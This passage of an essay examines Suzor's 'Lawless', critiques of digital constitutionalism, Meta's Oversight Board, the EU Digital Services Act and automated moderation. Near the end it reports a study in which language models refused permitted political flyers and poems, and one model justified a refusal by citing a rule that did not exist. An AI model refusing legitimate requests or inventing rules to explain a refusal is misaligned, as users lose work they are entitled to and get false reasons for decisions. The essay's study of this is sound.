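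He illustrates the problem with *Lloyd v Google*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2021. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google on behalf of more than four million people, alleging that it had used their data for commercial purposes without their knowledge. The court ruled that losing control of their data did not by itself entitle people to compensation. Each person would have to show what Google had done with their data and what damage they had suffered. Few people would do that for a small sum, even if Google had earned a great deal from the whole group.

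Golia's alternative is societal constitutionalism, a theory associated with the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner. In this theory, the economy, science and other parts of society can do harm by pursuing their own goals without limit, as governments can by pursuing power. The limits must come partly from within these systems, under outside pressure. For a social media company, whose goal is to keep people's attention, this would mean giving users and others a stable way to contest how it operates, beyond appeals against individual decisions.

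The charge of state-centeredness largely does not apply to Suzor. He begins with private power, refuses to treat companies as states and relies heavily on pressure from civil society. He also refers to Teubner, so he is closer to Golia than the label "liberal" suggests.

Golia's criticism of individual remedies is stronger. Notice, reasons and an appeal help Liddle, because Facebook made a decision about her, but they do little for someone who sees more and more enraging posts because a ranking algorithm has learned that anger keeps people reading. Suzor counts algorithms and design as forms of government, and he asks companies to explain their systems as a whole. Those explanations would help outsiders find such a problem, but his recommendations give them no clear way to make a company fix it. Golia reports that other critics have accused the field of "procedural fetishism", and here the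 accusation has some force even against Suzor.

### The objection that law created the power

Petros Terzis rejects the whole project. He complains, among other things, that its supporters write as if companies became powerful because law was absent, when law helped build their power. The European Commission allowed Google to buy the advertising company DoubleClick, and European data protection law explicitly accepts direct marketing as a legitimate reason for using people's data. If law made these businesses possible, more law of the same kind may not restrain them.

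Suzor's argument survives this objection, even though the title *Lawless* makes it an obvious one to raise. He uses "lawless" to describe arbitrary power, and much of the first part of his book is about laws that strengthen companies, such as section 230. Suzor writes that companies have no duty to govern accountably because of "the way that we currently regulate" them. Terzis more directly criticizes later European writers, such as Giovanni De Gregorio, who describes technology companies as expanding into spaces that lawmakers left open.

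A second criticism applies more directly to Suzor. Terzis argues that supporters of digital constitutionalism mistake users for citizens, when companies treat them as a source of data and profit. Users can argue about which moderation policy is better, but not about whether advertising should pay for social media. Scholars who call this arrangement constitutional may lend legitimacy to a business whose basic design nobody outside the company can change.

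Suzor can reply that he calls the present arrangement lawless, never constitutional, and that he would let companies earn legitimacy only by accepting limits. But he also tells companies to do more to "maintain their legitimacy", so his reforms, if they worked, would help Facebook keep its position. His closing recommendations don't include breaking up large companies or replacing advertising as their source of income. For a reader who thinks no company should have this much power, fair procedures may make things worse by making that power easier to accept. Someone whose account is suspended tomorrow would probably still prefer an appeal, and Terzis offers that person little in the meantime.

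Terzis also objects to the phrase "constitutional moment", which Suzor uses for the present opportunity to change how companies govern. The phrase comes from the American scholar Bruce Ackerman, who used it for a time when a popular movement succeeds in changing a country's basic political agenda. Terzis thinks scholars who apply it to the internet overlook a much longer history of governments and corporations building each other's power. The criticism is fair as history, but Suzor's case for making companies explain their decisions and allow appeals doesn't depend on the problem being new.

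### Yilma's defense

Yilma, a founding member of an academic network on digital constitutionalism, answers critics who regard the idea as cover for corporate interests. He argues that they overlook the internet bills of rights and who wrote them. Campaigners, parliaments and international organizations have proposed these documents, often to restrain companies or governments. Some have influenced official policy, including UN resolutions on privacy that took up themes such as encryption.

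Yilma therefore proposes treating digital constitutionalism as a discourse, meaning a continuing discussion about rights and power. He calls it unfinished, gradual and "hortatory", in that it urges people to act without binding them. This answers Maroni's complaint about language fairly well, since nobody expects a discussion to meet the standards of a constitution. It also gives up much of what Suzor wants, because a company can take part in a discussion for years without changing how it treats anyone. Suzor agrees that human rights provide a language for building consensus, but he wants that consensus to lead to reviews, appeals and laws.

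### Limits that a company can withdraw

A company that did everything Suzor asks could later undo it. Facebook gave its users a vote and then took it away under its own rules. This objection applies directly to Suzor because he hopes that social pressure will "force technology companies to create their own constitutional limits", and a company can usually abolish limits it created itself.

Suzor replies that the pressure has to continue, so he wants permanent institutions to watch the companies. Pressure can work, as it did in 2013 when companies suspended their advertising on Facebook. But the campaigners had shocking screenshots to show those advertisers, and they would have nothing comparable if a company quietly made its appeals slower or narrower.

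Binding law is a better answer, since Facebook can't repeal a statute. But it brings back the danger that governments will use the same power to censor, so much depends on what the statute requires. Another possibility is contract law, where, according to Celeste, Suzor's earlier work aimed to introduce constitutional principles that would then shape how companies regulate themselves. Courts could then refuse to enforce a clause that lets a company remove anyone at its sole discretion, and could hold the company to the procedures it had promised. But users would still have to sue, and few would do so over a three-day suspension.

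## The remedy in practice: Meta's Oversight Board, European law and automated decisions

In May 2020, less than a year after *Lawless* came out, Facebook (now Meta) named Suzor one of the first members of its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts who review its decisions about what people can post. The Board is much like the independent reviewers he asks for in the book. He is still a member, which makes him a participant as well as an analyst, with a stake in the Board's success.

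### How the Oversight Board works

Someone who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post, or to leave one up, first appeals to the company. If Meta stands by its decision, the person can appeal to the Board, which picks a small number of cases. Meta can also refer difficult cases to the Board. The Board checks each decision against Meta's policies and values and international human rights law, then publishes a ruling with reasons.

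The Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta, but its broader recommendations about rules and systems are only advice. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the rulings include short ones on posts where Meta reversed its own decision after the Board took the case, and rapid ones in emergencies.

A 2023 case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, shows the difference. He had threatened his opponents with violence in a video on his Facebook page. Meta removed the video as the Board ordered, but rejected its recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Cambodia's government barred 22 people connected with Meta, including Suzor, from entering the country.

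Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. Meta can't take back the money it contributes, and separate trustees decide how to spend it, according to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added enough to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The trust protects members from pressure over particular rulings better than it protects the Board if Meta loses interest in it.

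The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 recommendations since 2021 and classed 74% of them as implemented, in progress or describing work Meta said it was already doing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counted 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 and gave a figure of 80%, which includes recommendations whose feasibility Meta had only promised to explore. Neither percentage measures how many recommendations changed anything for users.

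On the Board's advice, Meta let people who appealed a removal indicate what they had meant by the post. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals, and eight in ten of those users took the option, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). A third of them chose "it was a joke." Meta also began warning people before they published something that might break a rule. Meta reported in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) that it now notifies nearly everyone whose post it restricts for breaking local law.

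The Board helps very few people directly, though. Those seven million appeals came in a single month and concerned one set of rules. A hundred rulings would have settled one in 70,000 of them.

### Meta's rule changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write. It also dropped its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and calling women "household objects or property", and stopped scanning for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company published no examples or error rates to support this. Suzor warned at the time that cutting back fact-checking could raise tensions on the platforms.

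The Board responded in April with case decisions and 17 recommendations. It criticized Meta for acting hastily and for not publishing any assessment of how the changes would affect human rights. In one of the cases, it ordered Meta to remove three posts that had supported anti-immigrant riots in Britain the previous summer. Meta had to obey because the Board can overrule it on particular posts, but Meta still writes the rules and did not have to restore the old ones.

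Meta did ask the Board for advice on expanding Community Notes to other countries. According to the summary in CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026), the Board answered that the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checkers. Meta had stopped using fact-checkers in the United States about a year earlier.

The Board has also been slow to reach the decisions that affect users most. It did not take up Meta's general approach to disabling accounts until its sixth year. In June 2026 it found that a ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In October the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement about Meta's handling of the Brazilian elections and of an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. *Oversight board blasts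 Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics suspected suppression. Users could not find out which explanation was right, much as Liddle could not find out why her photograph broke the nudity rule.

Most of the Board's strongest defenders work for it or for Meta. Turner, writing for Meta, calls it an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". Two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), recommend a similar arrangement to AI developers in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. A more detached article in Just Security supports the Board as one layer of oversight among several, including civil-society watchdogs and academic labs, but concedes that its creation by Meta is a flaw.

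Critics mostly doubt the Board's reach. In Bhattacharya's *Meta's Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*, Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, questioned whether the Board can identify systemic harms and change product decisions. The Board has admitted to frustrations, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. It has improved Meta's notices and appeals, but when Meta changed its rules in 2025, the Board could only object afterward.

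### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone further by making several of Suzor's demands legal duties. Its Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. Four of the Act's articles closely match demands in the book.

| Article | What the Act requires | What Suzor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Clear terms that explain the use of algorithms and human review, and enforcement with regard for users' fundamental rights | Clearer rules, guided by human rights |
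| 17 | A specific reason for each removal, demotion or suspension, including whether software made the decision | Explanations of individual decisions |
| 20 | A free complaint system, open for at least six months, in which software can't decide alone | Appeals |
| 21 | Access to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company | Independent review |

A dispute body under Article 21 has to consider any eligible complaint, while the Oversight Board chooses its cases. But the platform does not have to follow the dispute body's decision. It only has to cooperate in good faith and pay the fees if it loses. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust.

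By the European Commission's count, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the complaint systems since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30%. The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. They reviewed a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This suggests that platforms' internal reviews miss many mistakes, though it doesn't mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong, since people with a strong case are more likely to persist.

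In July 2024 an Amsterdam court applied the duty to give reasons, ruling that X, formerly Twitter, had broken Article 17 when it made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find without properly explaining why. Users rarely discover this kind of restriction, so a right to an explanation matters more here than it does for a removal they can see.

Complaint systems can also meet the letter of the law and still give users little chance to argue their case. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users submit explanations or evidence with their appeals. Meta disputed that it had broken the law. The Board had arranged for users to be able to choose "it was a joke" from a menu, which gives them some help but much less than a hearing would.

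The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other failings, including restricting researchers' access to public data. Suzor regards such access as essential to holding platforms to account. Companies also now report regularly under the Act, though Meta (2025) noted that it couldn't always separate Facebook's figures from those of its other services. Meta cut its voluntary reports from four a year to two and, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), gave the Act's reporting requirements as one reason.

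European law lets platforms choose most of their own rules. It protects only people in the EU, so Liddle, who was in Melbourne, could not have used it.

### What automated systems get wrong

Suzor argues in *Lawless* that software is good at catching spam and copies of material that people have already identified, but bad at judging anything that depends on context. Software that learns from past decisions can learn the biases in them. According to the Oversight Board, machines made most content moderation decisions by 2024. The Board's cases largely support Suzor's account.

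One early case concerned a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms. Five of its photographs showed nipples. Meta's rules allowed this for medical purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese, but a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, removed the post anyway. After the Board's ruling, Meta improved the software's ability to read text in images. During 30 days in early 2023, this change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed.

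Matching copies is more reliable, but only if the original decision was right. A human reviewer at Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and the software then removed it wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. Meta had treated each appeal as a separate mistake, as Facebook's staff once did with the false reports against drag performers.

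A serious failure of due process came during the war in Gaza. In late 2023 Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed posts from the region. One classifier removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal without anyone at Meta having looked at the video.

### AI-generated intimate images

In July 2024 the Board decided two cases about AI-made or AI-altered pictures of naked women, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had removed the American picture from Facebook. The Indian picture stayed on Instagram after a user reported it, because Meta automatically closed reports that nobody reviewed within 48 hours. The user appealed, and Meta's system closed the appeal in the same way. Meta took the picture down only after the Board selected the case.

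Meta also gave the two women different protection against copies. It had put the American picture in its bank of banned images, so software could find new uploads. When the Board asked why it had not done the same for the Indian picture, Meta replied that it had relied on news reports, and there were none about that picture. This practice puts women who aren't famous at a disadvantage, because the news will almost never cover their cases.

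The Board ruled that both pictures should come down. Meta's rule was about "derogatory sexualized photoshop", a phrase few victims would think to look for. The Board advised the company to base the rule on lack of consent, and to treat the use of AI as a sign that the woman had not agreed. Labeling the picture as fake would not be enough, since the harm comes from people sharing and viewing it.

In 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision on another AI-generated sexualized video that a user had reported. That September it also ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and called Meta's rules fundamentally inadequate (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

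### Language models as moderators

Meta is now replacing part of its moderation system with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. An LLM can read a written rule and apply it to a post, whereas an older classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside moderators (Meta, 2026). It said it would use these tools more widely if they consistently outperformed its current methods, and described the results so far only as promising. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported that the tools were built on LLMs, but it presented this condition as an existing result, quoting Meta as claiming that they "consistently perform better."

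In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta did not give the original error rate, so outsiders can't work out how many mistakes remained. The company also promised, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. It made no equally specific promise about appeals over single posts, for which European users can rely on Article 20.

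Meta does publish an overall error rate. In mid-2026 about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one in eleven was wrong on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram. Meta has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, a far lower figure because most posts never face any action. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* put the number of mistakes in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day across the two platforms.

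These figures cover people, older software and LLMs together, so they don't measure how accurate the LLMs are. They also leave out abuse that Meta failed to remove. There is some evidence that Meta is missing less of it. Meta credits LLMs with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from about 0.10% to about 0.07% of what people viewed in six months.

The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but coverage doesn't guarantee equal quality. Panelists in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* warned that LLMs perform poorly in languages with little training text, such as Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) raised similar worries about sarcasm and coded language. They welcomed the plan overall but wanted Meta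 to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

Suzor wants decisions that people can understand and challenge, so better accuracy alone would not satisfy him. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) applies a similar standard. It argues that speed and accuracy matter most in easy cases, while hard cases need reasoned justification and a role for the user. On this view, LLMs are most useful for identifying hard cases, explaining decisions and helping human reviewers find context.

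### Suzor's research on language models

Suzor had tested this possibility in a pilot study with Nelson, *GPT4 v the Oversight Board* (2024), which supplied OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's hate speech policy and the facts of cases the Board had already decided. In almost all of them, the model's decisions and explanations were close to the Board's. This was striking because the Board tends to choose cases that older software gets wrong.

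The test was also easy in some ways. The researchers refined their instructions on the same decisions they used to judge the results, and GPT-4's training data may have included some of those published decisions. The researchers acknowledged that small changes in wording could affect the answers and that the method might not work on new material. They also assumed that the Board's rulings, which Suzor had helped to make, were correct.

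By 2026 Suzor was more concerned with the rules inside language models. He led the Board's study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, which tested ten models from six companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers asked each model for protest flyers, satirical poems and opinions about leaders and institutions in ten places, five that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). They repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

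The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive countries, and 14% of those about the other countries. The requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal. The gap varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries and none about the rest. When the researchers asked for opinions, refusal rates were the same for both groups of countries.

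The overall difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the sample had only ten countries. Taiwan strongly protects speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate, so nervousness about China may matter as well as local law. The breakdown for Taiwan also appears to contain a mistake. It lists refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, which had none in the main results, and seems to attach several models' figures to the wrong names, but this doesn't affect the averages.

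The most interesting finding for a reader of *Lawless* is that an LLM may justify a refusal with a rule that doesn't exist. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and in one refusal it cited a rule against targeting any political figure "regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, and as far as the researchers could tell, no such rule existed. This is a problem for using LLMs to explain moderation decisions, because a user may get a clear, confident reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Due process would require someone to check that the stated rule exists and that the system applies it to everyone.

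In his commentary *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor writes that nobody knows exactly why the models behave this way, and that poor checking by the companies could explain much of it without any deliberate censorship. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, uses the word "censorship" more freely. The term seems too strong for now, since the study measured only what the models produced, and a person in Brisbane can still write the flyer themselves or try another model. The case for concern is stronger where many products rely on one model and their users don't know which.

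In its study, the Board asks AI developers for much the same things Suzor asked of platforms in 2019. They should check their models for effects on human rights, publish how they respond to government demands, and tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. Yoshino and Lemos go further and want independent overseers for AI companies. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discuss this proposal in *Scaling Laws*. The Board has no authority over any of these developers' models, including Meta's. It has tried to arrange work with other companies, but as of April 2026 Meta had declined to move the process forward, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.
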